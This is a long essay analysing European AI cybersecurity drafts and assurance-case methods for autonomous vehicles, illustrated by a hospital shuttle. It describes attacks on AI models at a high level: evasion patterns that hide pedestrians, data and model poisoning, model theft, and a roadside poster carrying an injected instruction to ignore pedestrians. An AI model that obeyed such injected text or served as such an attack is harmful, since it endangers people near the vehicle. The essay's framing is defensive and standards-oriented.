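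Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities, which in ordinary security usage are weaknesses, and clause 8 covers threats, which are things that could exploit them. The shuttle's shortage of training images showing people sitting on the ground is a vulnerability, and the threat is that somebody exploits it to cause a collision. Starting with vulnerabilities makes sense because developers usually know more about their own model than about who might attack it. But they may notice some weaknesses only after reading about an attack on a similar system. Each clause ends with a subclause that links vulnerabilities, threats and measures, so a provider can presumably start with either vulnerabilities or threats.

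The open text leaves some doubt about who counts as an attacker. Article 15(5) and the draft's introduction refer to unauthorised third parties, while the draft's definition of cybersecurity, taken from recital 76 of the Act, refers to "malicious" third parties. Suppose a contractor's employee who labels pictures for the shuttle takes a bribe to label some of them wrongly. This person is malicious, but has permission to edit the labels and may not be a third party. It would be strange if the same false labels counted as data poisoning only when an outsider had added them.

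In clause 9, the provider determines which cybersecurity risks are relevant and decides which to accept. The clause ends with a link to the risk control measures for the whole AI system, which a different draft covers.

### One risk process and two meanings of risk

The other draft, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in the same month. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk. The provider then applies controls in an order of priority and evaluates the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then overall.

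prEN 18282 creates no second process of this kind. According to its introduction, it provides methods for finding AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats and risks that a provider can consider within the overall process. The introduction does not name prEN 18228, but a provider working under the AI Act will probably use it.

A single process is better for the shuttle. Its detector might miss a pedestrian because of a printed pattern or fog, and the pedestrian is in the same danger either way. A lower speed limit reduces both risks. A security team working alone might count only the protection against patterns and conclude that the limit was not worth the delay to patients. The limit is easier to justify when one team counts both benefits.

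prEN 18282 and prEN 18228 assess different kinds of risk. prEN 18282 includes the AI Act's definition of risk, based on the probability and severity of harm, but also defines cybersecurity risk separately, in terms adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act. That definition concerns "loss or disruption" from an incident, and a note to it refers to harm to an organisation, whereas prEN 18228 explicitly excludes managing risks that organisations face.

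Theft of the shuttle's detector, for example, could be a high cybersecurity risk because it could cause the developers a serious commercial loss. In the risk management process, the theft counts only if it could lead to harm to people, for instance if the thief uses the copy to develop patterns that hide a pedestrian. Someone has to translate every risk that passes from one process to the other. If clause 9 does not explain how, two competent providers could produce very different risk files for the same vehicle.

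prEN 18228 also depends on another unfinished text. Its only normative reference is to Part 1 of prEN 18229, under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight". By July 2026 JTC 21 had divided these subjects among three parts, with only logging left in Part 1, as a list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows. The reference will therefore need correcting. prEN 18282 has no normative references, so it can at least be finished without waiting for another document.

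### Five kinds of measure for each attack

Clause 10 is the longest part of the method, at about 12 pages. It divides each of the five attack families in Article 15(5) by the Act's five kinds of measure (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control), giving 25 combinations, each with its own heading. Clause 11 covers testing. The table pairs each attack family with the test whose heading fits it best.

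| Subject | Measures | Closest test heading |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1 | 11.4 Poisoning resistance testing |
| Model poisoning | 10.2 | 11.4 Poisoning resistance testing |
| Model evasion | 10.3 | 11.5 Adversarial testing |
| Confidentiality attacks | 10.4 | 11.6 Confidentiality testing |
| Model flaws | 10.5 | 11.7 Model or algorithm exploitation testing |
| Generative AI | 10.6 | None of its own |

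The free sample defines only two of the five kinds of measure, because the definitions are in alphabetical order. "Detect" means identifying an attack or attempted attack during training, deployment or operation. "Control" means limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time, so that the system can keep operating within acceptable risk levels.

To counter evasion, the shuttle's developers could train the detector on people wearing unusual patterns (prevent) and compare the camera's results with those of a laser scanner, treating disagreement as a warning (detect). The vehicle could slow down and alert an operator after a warning (respond). The developers could later retrain the detector on the recorded pattern (resolve), and a permanent speed limit would reduce the harm from any pattern they had not yet seen (control).

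Other combinations are harder to fill. If an attacker has reconstructed a patient's face from the model, nobody can make the face secret again, and retraining without the patient's pictures only prevents further leaks. With model flaws, prevention is often difficult to separate from ordinary quality work, since both may consist of collecting better images. The Act requires its measures only "where appropriate", so a provider can probably leave some combinations empty if it explains why. The advantage of 25 separate headings is that an assessor can see which ones are empty. Under ETSI's standard, by comparison, a developer could write a respectable threat analysis that never mentioned evasion.

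Clause 10.6, which follows the five families, covers generative AI in about a page at most, without subheadings for the five kinds of measure. The draft defines direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a system crafted instructions as part of the input, and indirect prompt injection, which ETSI also lists. Neither term appears in Article 15(5), but both attacks could fall under the draft's definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

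A page seems very little for this subject. If the shuttle's makers replaced its detector with a general model that also understands text, a roadside poster could contain an instruction to ignore pedestrians, and the developers would need measures of all five kinds against it. Working Group 5 may expect them to find most of these measures under evasion. If so, a cross-reference would help, unless the clause already has one.

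The numbering of clause 10 differs between the Slovenian and German editions of the CEN-CENELEC draft. In the Slovenian edition, the part on evasion begins with a general subclause that is missing from the German edition's table of contents. As a result, 10.3.3 covers detection in one edition and response in the other. Anyone who sorts comments from both countries by clause number will have to check which edition each commenter used.

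### Testing and records

Clause 11 of prEN 18282 includes a subclause on "life cycle triggers", presumably the events that call for a new test. It could settle whether a company must retest a retrained detector before sending it to every vehicle, which ETSI's baseline leaves open. If the draft lists retraining as a trigger and uses "shall" for the new test, it is stricter than ETSI's baseline on one of the points that matter most for a vehicle.

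The part on adversarial testing has separate subclauses on choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Those assumptions matter because a detector may do well against an attacker who has only seen the shuttle drive past and must guess which patterns will confuse it, but fail badly against one who has a stolen copy of the detector and can perfect a pattern beforehand. A test result therefore means little unless the report states what the testers assumed the attacker knew.

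Clause 11.8 covers "composite and red-team testing". A red team is a group that attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. "Composite" probably means combinations of attacks, such as stealing a model and then using it to prepare an evasion. Separate tests for confidentiality and evasion could miss this, because each might show a tolerable weakness while the two weaknesses together let an attacker hide a pedestrian from the vehicle.

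The documentation in clause 12 follows the steps of the analysis: circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and testing. A reader should therefore be able to trace a speed limit back to the vulnerability that made it necessary. The clause ends with the instructions for use, which go to the organisation that operates the system. The hospital needs to know about the speed limit, and ideally the reason for it, because a manager may otherwise raise it to shorten waiting times.

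### Four principles for reading the draft

The introduction contains four principles for interpreting and applying the document. According to Principle 1, the draft applies to high-risk AI systems under the Act but can also apply to others. A shuttle maker whose product falls under vehicle legislation could therefore use the method voluntarily. According to Principle 2, the draft complements conventional cybersecurity and does not replace requirements on matters such as data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights.

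Principle 3 gives providers the most freedom, because techniques for AI security are still developing and are not equally mature or available for every kind of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. For example, researchers can sometimes prove that no small change to an image will alter a model's answer, but such proofs are much harder for a large detector working on street scenes. The shuttle's developers could instead add a laser scanner that does not depend on the camera and explain why it gives comparable protection.

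A standard needs some flexibility of this kind, because otherwise it would either require methods that do not work for many systems or include only the few that work for all of them. The provider has to justify the alternative measure, but the principle does not expressly require evidence that the original technique was unattainable. It also leaves unclear whether a technique that is merely expensive counts as unattainable. A company could therefore buy a cheaper protection and give a reasonable justification for it without showing that it had tried anything better.

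The principles appear in the introduction, which adds to the uncertainty. Under the usual drafting rules for European and international standards, an introduction contains no requirements, so the draft uses "needs to be interpreted and applied" instead of "shall". A provider that relies on Principle 3 would be in a much stronger position if clause 5 or clause 10 repeated it. Otherwise, an assessor could argue that a "shall" in clause 10 takes priority over an explanation in the introduction.

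Principle 4 states that cybersecurity risks cannot all be eliminated. The draft's measures aim at "appropriate" resilience and do not guarantee protection against every possible attack. ETSI's standard contains a similar warning. A successful attack on the shuttle would therefore not in itself prove that its makers had failed to follow the draft, and conformity with the draft is weak evidence that no attack will succeed. Principle 4 also refers to the state of the art, so measures that were proportionate when the shuttle went on sale may no longer be so after researchers publish a better defence.

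### The promise of objective criteria

The scope ends with the most ambitious claim in the open text, that the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. Such criteria would be a considerable advance on Article 15(5), which leaves "appropriate" unexplained.

An objective criterion for the shuttle might require the detector to find at least 995 of 1,000 people wearing adversarial patterns at a distance of 20 metres. Two laboratories running that test would usually agree on whether the vehicle had passed. A requirement for "sufficient" resistance would leave the decision to the assessor.

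Such criteria would most naturally appear in clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", but that clause takes up only a fraction of a page. In the Slovenian edition, clauses 11.7, 11.8, 11.9, 12 and 12.1 all begin on page 39. In the German edition, clause 11.9 shares page 40 with the start of clause 12 and its first three subclauses. This is too little space for separate pass marks for five attack families and many kinds of AI system, but it could hold a general rule, such as one requiring providers to set their own pass marks before they begin testing.

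Criteria may also appear in clause 5.3, which deals with required outcomes, in clause 9.3, which deals with accepting risks, or in the pages on measures, which could contain conditions that a solution must meet. Criteria need not be numerical. For example, two assessors can check whether "the provider has recorded the source of every training image" and get the same result, although meeting this criterion is little evidence of how well the detector resists an attack.

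prEN 18228 uses the same phrase in a more modest way. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, and its scope states that it does not specify acceptable levels. This is understandable for a document that has to cover both exam marking and biometric identification, since no single error rate would make sense for both. The same problem applies to prEN 18282. But there the scope says that the document itself "provides" the criteria, which is a stronger commitment than telling companies to write their own.

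On the available evidence, the draft probably offers a procedure for reaching a decision, with some conditions assessors can check and few if any numerical limits. That could be useful, because a company that has to fix its pass mark in advance can't lower it after a bad result. But two shuttle makers could still choose very different pass marks. The draft's scope should be more modest unless the paid pages contain considerably more than their headings suggest.

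### Annex ZA and the link to the law

A European Standard written for a particular law usually ends with an annex linking it to that law. In prEN 18282 this is Annex ZA (pages 52 to 54), which relates the standard to the AI Act requirements it aims to cover. Such annexes normally contain a table matching legal requirements to the corresponding clauses. The foreword calls the annex an integral part of the document, although it is informative and adds no requirements.

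If the Commission cites the standard, a provider will need the annex to see which clauses it must follow to benefit from the presumption of conformity, and for which parts of Article 15(5). The list of attacks is easy to match to the standard because clause 10 follows it closely. The general duty of resilience at the start of the paragraph is harder to match because it isn't limited to AI-specific vulnerabilities. For example, an attacker who logs in with a stolen password and replaces the shuttle's detector has altered its performance without using any AI technique.

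A standard that leaves out conventional cybersecurity can therefore cover only part of that general duty, and the table in Annex ZA should make this clear. If the table listed all of Article 15(5) without qualification, providers might believe they had a presumption of conformity for protections the standard does not contain. The new route through the Cyber Resilience Act may fill much of the gap for products covered by that law.

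### The enquiry and the present status

National bodies opened the public enquiry on 15 May 2026. It closed on 14 July in Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian page on the draft, and on 15 July in Germany. People in any CEN-CENELEC member country could comment without belonging to their national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

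The result of the enquiry does not appear to be public. In July 2026 Portail Qualité still listed prEN 18282 and prEN 18228 as under development, and neither seems to have been published since. A catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date, but the entry predates the close of the enquiry, so that date does not reflect the votes or comments.

A positive result is far from certain. The quality management draft, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that too few national members were in favour and that the draft also fell short when votes were weighted by population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments, and JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London to discuss requests for reconsideration. Because the enquiry failed, that standard went through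 a formal vote after all.

The failure did not delay prEN 18286 for long. The finished standard was announced about six months after its enquiry ended, and the Commission's citation took effect less than three months later. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be published around January 2027 and cited in the spring, well before the first high-risk requirements begin to apply that December. The process could take longer because the Commission has to check whether the technical requirements are detailed enough, and it is likely to examine acceptance criteria that are only a few lines long.

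If the enquiry was positive, JTC 21 could proceed directly to publication and leave the comments for the next version. CEN plans a stricter rule for standards in general from early 2027. According to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a committee will be able to publish directly after a positive enquiry only if it has considered all the comments and agreed no technical changes. Otherwise it will have to request a four-week formal vote. For prEN 18282, the extra month would be well worth taking to correct the definition of "circumstances", close the gap in Principle 3 and make the scope match the contents.

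## Assurance cases for autonomous ground vehicles

A shuttle maker that conformed to both EN 304 223 and a finished prEN 18282 would have an inventory of its models, a threat analysis and test results. The hospital would still have to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the shuttle drive among its patients. Many safety engineers believe the decision requires an argument about the particular vehicle in its particular surroundings. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, and a research group at the University of York have developed this view in the most detail.

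### Why compliance and test driving fall short

Carmakers often justify trust in software by showing that it complies with standards. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf et al., 2019) argued that autonomous systems had no validated standards to comply with, and expected future standards to have "an important, yet indirect role" in justifying how a system behaves. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020), a two-part set of technical notes, stated that for machine-learning components "it is not possible to rely on standards".

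Test driving alone is an impractical way to show that an autonomous vehicle is safe. In the second part of the notes, Bloomfield and colleagues quoted an estimate that a vehicle would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its safety in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Test driving provides even weaker evidence about attacks, because someone who has designed a pattern to hide pedestrians can wait until the trials are over before using it.

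The York group's reasoning would hold even if good standards existed. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that "safety is inherently context-sensitive". A claim that a component is safe only makes sense for a particular system, the component's role in it, and the environment and its hazards. A detector that often misses people 40 metres away may be acceptable in a shuttle that can stop within 5 metres, but it would be lethal in a lorry on a main road.

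In machine learning, example data also replace the detailed specification that testers would normally check software against. Good results on those examples do not show that the shuttle will recognise a patient wrapped in a blanket.

The complaint about missing standards is dated, because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published documents on AI in road vehicles and on automated driving. The argument from context holds up much better, because whoever writes a general requirement cannot know which campus a vehicle will drive on. ETSI's standard and the CEN-CENELEC draft both leave the local decision to the company, and an assurance case is a sensible place to justify it. Adelard still values standards for spreading good practice and shared terms, and points out that most system-level standards already require a safety case of some kind.

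### A small example in two notations

Adelard's notation consists of claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about a property of the system, evidence is the facts that support the claim, and an argument is an explanation of why the evidence is enough. The idea goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments in the same way in the 1950s.

The claim "the shuttle is safe for pedestrians" is too vague for any test to support or refute. CAE offers five standard steps, called blocks, for linking such a claim to evidence. *Concretion* replaces it with a more precise claim, that on the campus roads, at up to 15 kilometres an hour, the shuttle stops before it hits anyone in its path. *Decomposition* splits this into two claims, that the detector recognises people at least 5 metres ahead and that the shuttle can stop within 5 metres.

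*Calculation* can support the second claim. At 15 kilometres an hour, the shuttle travels about 4.2 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it travels 2.1 metres before braking and 2.9 metres while braking. The total of 5 metres is just short enough. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one, such as a test vehicle with the same brakes. Finally, *evidence incorporation* attaches the brake measurements.

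Each step also needs a side claim to justify it. The decomposition assumes that detection at 5 metres and braking within 5 metres are together sufficient. They are not if somebody steps out from behind a parked ambulance 2 metres ahead. Test reports on the detector and the brakes would not reveal this, because both could work perfectly. The mistake is in the reasoning, so a reviewer can find it only if someone has written that reasoning down.

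Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the York group uses, expresses much the same content with different symbols.

| Role | CAE | GSN | In the shuttle's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to establish | Claim | Goal | The shuttle can stop within 5 metres |
| Reasoning | Argument | Strategy | Consider detection and braking separately |
| Supporting facts | Evidence | Solution | Report on brake measurements |
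| Conditions | Part of the claim or its description | Context | Campus roads, up to 15 km/h |
| Statement accepted without support | Assumption | Assumption | The road is free of ice |

Engineers can save a successful GSN argument as a pattern, with placeholders in curly brackets for the details of a new system. Reusing a pattern saves effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that an argument reused in the wrong setting can be dangerous. For example, a pattern written for a shuttle with a human attendant might depend on someone on board being able to press a stop button.

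### The six stages of AMLAS

The York method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), provides a GSN pattern for each of six stages. Developers work through the stages while they build the component, and go back to earlier stages when they find a problem at a later stage.

| Stage | What enters | What the resulting argument claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The vehicle's safety requirements; descriptions of the vehicle, its environment and the component | The component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment |
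| 2. Requirements | The allocated requirements and the descriptions of vehicle and environment | The machine-learning requirements faithfully express the allocated ones, and the model satisfies them |
| 3. Data | The machine-learning requirements | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The machine-learning requirements, development data and internal test data | The developers built the model in a suitable way |
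| 5. Verification | The model, the machine-learning requirements and separate verification data | The model satisfies each requirement on data it has not met before |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model, the target hardware and the descriptions of vehicle and environment | The component still satisfies its allocated requirements in the vehicle |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. In the scoping stage, engineers ask how a mistake by the detector could hurt someone. A missed sign could send the car into a junction at speed, and a false detection could cause a rear-end collision. They then require the detector to correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

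The camera provides many frames of each sign and the car does not need all of them, so the 95% figure is not as low as it seems. But the wording does not rule out applying the percentage to all frames pooled together, and a detector could then meet it while missing one sign in twenty completely.

The next stage translates these requirements into measures that suit a model, which outputs boxes on an image rather than measurements in metres. The York example uses mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes, and sets a minimum of 0.90. The model must also reach this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with damaged or partly hidden signs. Because the score combines several kinds of mistake, two detectors with the same score may miss very different numbers of signs. The developers therefore have to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees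 that the three original requirements are met, and much of the safety case depends on how well they show this.

AMLAS specifies four properties for the data. *Relevance* means that the data resemble what the vehicle will encounter, *accuracy* includes correct labels, among other things, *balance* concerns the number of examples of each class, and *completeness* means covering the expected conditions. The example uses German street images for a car that will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. The team also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because it has too few. The people who collect the verification data work independently of the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to that data.

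During the learning stage, developers log their decisions and the reasons for them. In the example, they start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck because the driving scenes are similar. This similarity is a good reason to expect the network to perform well, but it does not address model poisoning. A shuttle maker would have to add a claim that nobody had tampered with the network. The file hashes that ETSI requires developers to publish could support part of that claim, and the records it requires of where training data came from could support part of the data argument.

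Verification should be harder than ordinary testing. The York team recommends an "adversarial mindset" and adds images that combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs. It also increases the fog step by step until the model fails. In an illustrative plot, the model's score falls below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5 on the scale used, so the team has to argue that normal fog stays below that level. For some smaller networks, mathematical proofs can supplement the tests.

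Deployment can invalidate some of this work. The onboard computer may need a compact version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification on the car's hardware. The developers also record their assumptions about the environment and plan how to detect when these no longer hold. Monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody considered during design. When a team applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed that the software could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

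### From the component to the whole vehicle

The six arguments form one structure, with the scoping claim at the top and a development branch and a deployment branch below it. The requirements argument leads the development branch and depends on the verification results. The data and learning arguments give grounds for trusting the data and the model that the requirements argument refers to.

This structure becomes one part of the vehicle's safety case. The vehicle's engineers assign a requirement to the detector, and the detector's developers use the AMLAS argument to show why the detector meets it. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the engineers identified the right requirements. If the engineers never thought of people sitting on the ground, the developers could produce a flawless argument for a model that fails to detect such people.

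York also has guidance for the level above, called Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE). Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* described SACE as the first detailed process for creating a safety case for an autonomous system.

Engineers have applied AMLAS to pedestrian emergency braking, a wildfire alert system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. A team outside York did the braking study, so it is more useful evidence than York's own examples. These studies show that people can follow the method and that it produces a readable case. They do not compare systems built with and without AMLAS, so its effect on accidents is unknown. Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties from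 a safety perspective.

### TIGARS and its golf cart

TIGARS, a British-Japanese project that ran from 2018 to 2020, was an early trial of many of these ideas and produced the technical notes quoted above. Adelard led it, with City, University of London, the universities of Nagoya and Kanagawa, and the Japanese company Witz. The UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure and York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme funded it, according to Adelard's *TIGARS*. The York programme spent £12 million between 2018 and 2023 and supported 26 demonstrator projects around the world, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*.

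The project's generic assurance case begins with a claim of high confidence that the "system meets key properties". An engineer first has to decide which properties matter and what the system is, since a single vehicle and a city's whole transport service need different cases. The case then covers how much trust the system needs, whether that trust is justified when the system is first deployed, and whether it will remain justified as the vehicle, its surroundings and the threats change.

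The branch on initial trust follows the vehicle's architecture down to a sensor that uses machine learning, then divides into claims about the algorithm and claims about the software and hardware that run it. Bloomfield and colleagues (2019) found usable evidence for the second group. They analysed the code of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used object detector, without running it, and found memory leaks and unchecked data that could load wrong but plausible values into the network.

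Claims about the algorithm were much harder to support. According to the notes by Bloomfield and colleagues, verification techniques were not mature enough to justify claims about how a learned component behaves, even with proofs that small changes to an image leave the result unchanged. Nobody could have completed the generic case for a real vehicle at the time, so it was most useful for showing which evidence was missing.

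The test vehicle was a golf cart that controlled its own speed and was equipped with YOLO, a stereo camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR). The team tested it in a simulator and on rollers in a small laboratory, where it was meant to slow down for a panel printed with a picture of the back of a car. YOLO often classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the car, and occasionally identified laboratory equipment as a fridge.

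Other faults had little to do with machine learning. The cart always came to a complete stop after a single brake command, even a mistaken one. The LiDAR was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but it missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. When the testers moved the obstacle to where the LiDAR could detect it, the cart still braked much later than its data log indicated it should have. A safety case that included only the test after the move would have misrepresented the cart.

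None of these problems had appeared in the simulator. The simulator also processed only about 57 seconds of driving data per minute, and its timing varied from run to run, so the tests were not repeatable. Even where results matched expectations, Bloomfield and colleagues concluded, "it is not clear if we can trust them". The results from this one early prototype are much more useful for understanding how test evidence goes wrong than for judging how today's vehicles perform. A company could have filed every one of these reports to meet a requirement to test before release.

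### Putting a simpler monitor around the model

The team could not establish enough trust in the learned component, so it looked for ways to reduce the trust required. It adapted a safety monitor architecture from a standard for unmanned aircraft. In this architecture, a complex model drives the vehicle while a simpler system monitors for danger and can take over. The monitor may check the environment for conditions in which the model performs badly, the model's internal state for signs of trouble, or its outputs for forbidden behaviour. A recovery function then switches to other sensors, slows the vehicle or stops it.

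For the hospital shuttle, the monitor could be a laser scanner that triggers the brakes whenever something solid is within 6 metres ahead. It would not have to distinguish a person from a rubbish bin, so a printed pattern that confuses the camera should not affect it. The developers could support the claim "the scanner detects solid objects at 6 metres" much more easily than a claim that the system recognises every pedestrian.

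Such a monitor is feasible only if engineers can describe a region of safe and useful behaviour in simpler terms than the model itself. A slow shuttle may have such a region, but a car at motorway speed would need so much clear road ahead that the monitor could stop it in ordinary traffic. Every extra sensor also adds complexity and gives attackers another target, and designers should not assume that two sensors fail independently. The golf cart's LiDAR, which was part of its monitor, failed in the area it was meant to protect.

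### Making room for doubt

Adelard developed the generic case further for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) published templates for safety requirements, hazard analysis, the monitor, a machine-learning sensor and later changes to the system. The templates were intended for a surveillance drone and a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, though "not marsh or minefields". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the templates as influential.

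The main addition was the defeater, a recorded reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of the shuttle hitting a dummy. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, such as the discovery that all the test images came from sunny days. The engineers must answer each defeater with new evidence or a changed claim, or explain why it does not apply. Adelard held two workshops with outside experts in 2020 to collect defeaters for the templates.

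The templates also require a claim that the evidence is trustworthy. Adelard admits that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive", and suggests addressing trustworthiness once for the whole case where possible. In February 2021 the team had not yet filled in the templates for a specific vehicle, but said this was its next step.

Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of CAE that Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and the computer scientist John Rushby developed. It also uses confirmation theory, the study of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The TIGARS notes proposed, as an experiment, a measure that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published in 1952. If H is the claim and E the evidence, the support is

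(P(E given H) − P(E given not-H)) ÷ (P(E given H) + P(E given not-H)).

The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose an adequate pedestrian detector has a 95% chance of passing a test and an inadequate one has a 60% chance. A pass then gives support of only 0.23. If a harder test lowers those chances to 80% and 10%, a pass gives support of 0.78. The probabilities will usually be rough guesses, so the exact result means little. The formula is still useful because, to apply it, the engineer has to consider how likely a bad detector would be to pass.

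In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) tried to make Assurance 2.0 cases complete. The team, which included an author from the British self-driving company Wayve, divided a vehicle's case into requirements, verification and the period after deployment, then split these into 15 activities based on international standards. They examined each activity under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. A full case may have more than 150 parts.

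This makes it harder to forget something, but part of the result looks much like a compliance file. In the example based on Wayve's system, the evidence that the testing staff are suitable is their CVs and a report that they meet the job criteria. The evidence for monitoring methods is a set of documents that have passed an audit. All of these documents could be in order even if a shuttle failed to stop when it should. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence and plan to look for quantitative ones.

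### Vehicles that learn by trial and error or take instructions

AMLAS was written for models that learn from labelled examples. A reinforcement learning system instead learns by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving rewards for good results, so there is no fixed set of images to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six AMLAS stages but replaces the data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The four data properties now apply largely to the simulator, which must reproduce real physics accurately and cover the conditions the vehicle will meet.

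Their extension, AMLAS-RL, uses as its example a small simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It needs to succeed in only 60% of missions. The collision requirement gives a probability of 0.1, but its wording is ambiguous. It most plausibly means a collision in at most one mission in ten, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. An unclear requirement this early in a safety case can cause trouble because every later stage would rely on it.

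Vision-language-action models raise a different problem because they combine camera images with instructions in ordinary language to produce driving actions. A passenger might tell the vehicle to reverse while a child is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two GSN patterns, one arguing that a vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and the other that it accepts suitable ones. The second is needed because a vehicle that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless as transport. Engineers fill in the patterns by listing the effects of dangerous and safe instructions in nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

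The team applied the patterns to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator. One stated condition of the case is that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. An attacker deliberately chooses the worst moment, so random behaviour does not represent an attack, though it may be a fair stand-in for carelessness. The patterns concern instructions from users, so a malicious instruction on a roadside poster would need a separate branch.

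### Objections

A company that wants to sell a vehicle has an interest in a convincing assurance case, and a tidy diagram can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues, drawing on a paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, observe that GSN deals with the structure of an argument more than with whether its content is valid, and that engineers sometimes draw the diagrams to document decisions they have already made. They add that the same applies to CAE.

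Supporters of Assurance 2.0 recommend using counter-cases as well as defeaters. In a counter-case, someone tries to argue that the system is unsafe. This works well if that person wants to succeed. A developer under pressure to deliver can fill a diagram with doubts that are simple to answer, so the method works best with reviewers who gain nothing from approval. Starting before the design is final also helps, because the argument can still change it.

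Assurance cases also depend heavily on experts to judge how much fog to expect, whether a truck's network suits a car, and when a doubt no longer matters. Adelard describes the "calculus of confidence", a method for combining such judgements, as "very much a research topic". Two competent reviewers of the same case could therefore disagree about whether to let the shuttle drive.

Defenders of assurance cases usually argue, largely correctly, that judgement is unavoidable and that a case at least makes it visible. Companies that follow ETSI's baseline must also use judgement, often without having to explain it to an outsider. But making judgement visible does not resolve disagreements about it, and a case has no pass mark unless its authors or a regulator set one. For a simple property such as braking distance, a fixed limit in a standard is cheaper and easier to check than an argument.

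The objection that cases mostly cover development is harder to answer. According to Chen and colleagues, AMLAS focuses on the time before deployment, relies on manual work and does not fully address systems that learn while they operate. Lee and colleagues argue that a traditional safety case remains largely stable until the next design change or certification, whereas a supplier may update an AI model in ways the system's owner cannot control. After such an update, the existing safety case may no longer describe the vehicle accurately.

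All the main methods have some provision for keeping an assurance case up to date. The TIGARS case has a branch on future trust, Dstl has a template for change, and AMLAS covers monitoring in its last stage. So far these provisions mainly offer structure, and there are few published examples of a vehicle's case that engineers have maintained through years of use. York lists continuous assurance throughout a system's life as future work.

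A well-organised assurance case makes updates easier to handle. If the shuttle's makers retrain its detector, they can trace which claims depended on the old model. The brake measurements remain valid, while the verification results and the tests on the onboard computer need repeating. The case could therefore give the company a specific reason to run the new security tests that ETSI only recommends, but only a contract or a regulator can oblige it to do so.

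## The vehicle sector's own security and safety rules

Road vehicles already have a regulator with that power. In the EU, a manufacturer may sell a car, bus or lorry only after an authority has approved the vehicle type, and since July 2024 all new ones have also needed cybersecurity approval. Factory trucks and most field robots come under a separate law on machinery. In both sectors, EU legislators have left AI mainly to the sector's own rules instead of applying the AI Act directly.

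### The case for leaving vehicle AI to vehicle rules

An approval authority examines each vehicle type before it can be sold and can refuse approval. EN 304 223 is voluntary, so no authority has to approve a product against it before sale, and prEN 18282 is still a draft.

Vehicle engineers also start from hazards they have spent years rating. They rate how badly people get hurt when brakes engage by themselves or headlamps go out at night, and how often a driver can keep control. A general AI standard cannot contain these ratings because it has to suit exam marking as well as steering. An attack on a lane camera is dangerous because it can make the car steer wrongly, and the people who know how far a car can drift before it hits something mostly work in the vehicle industry.

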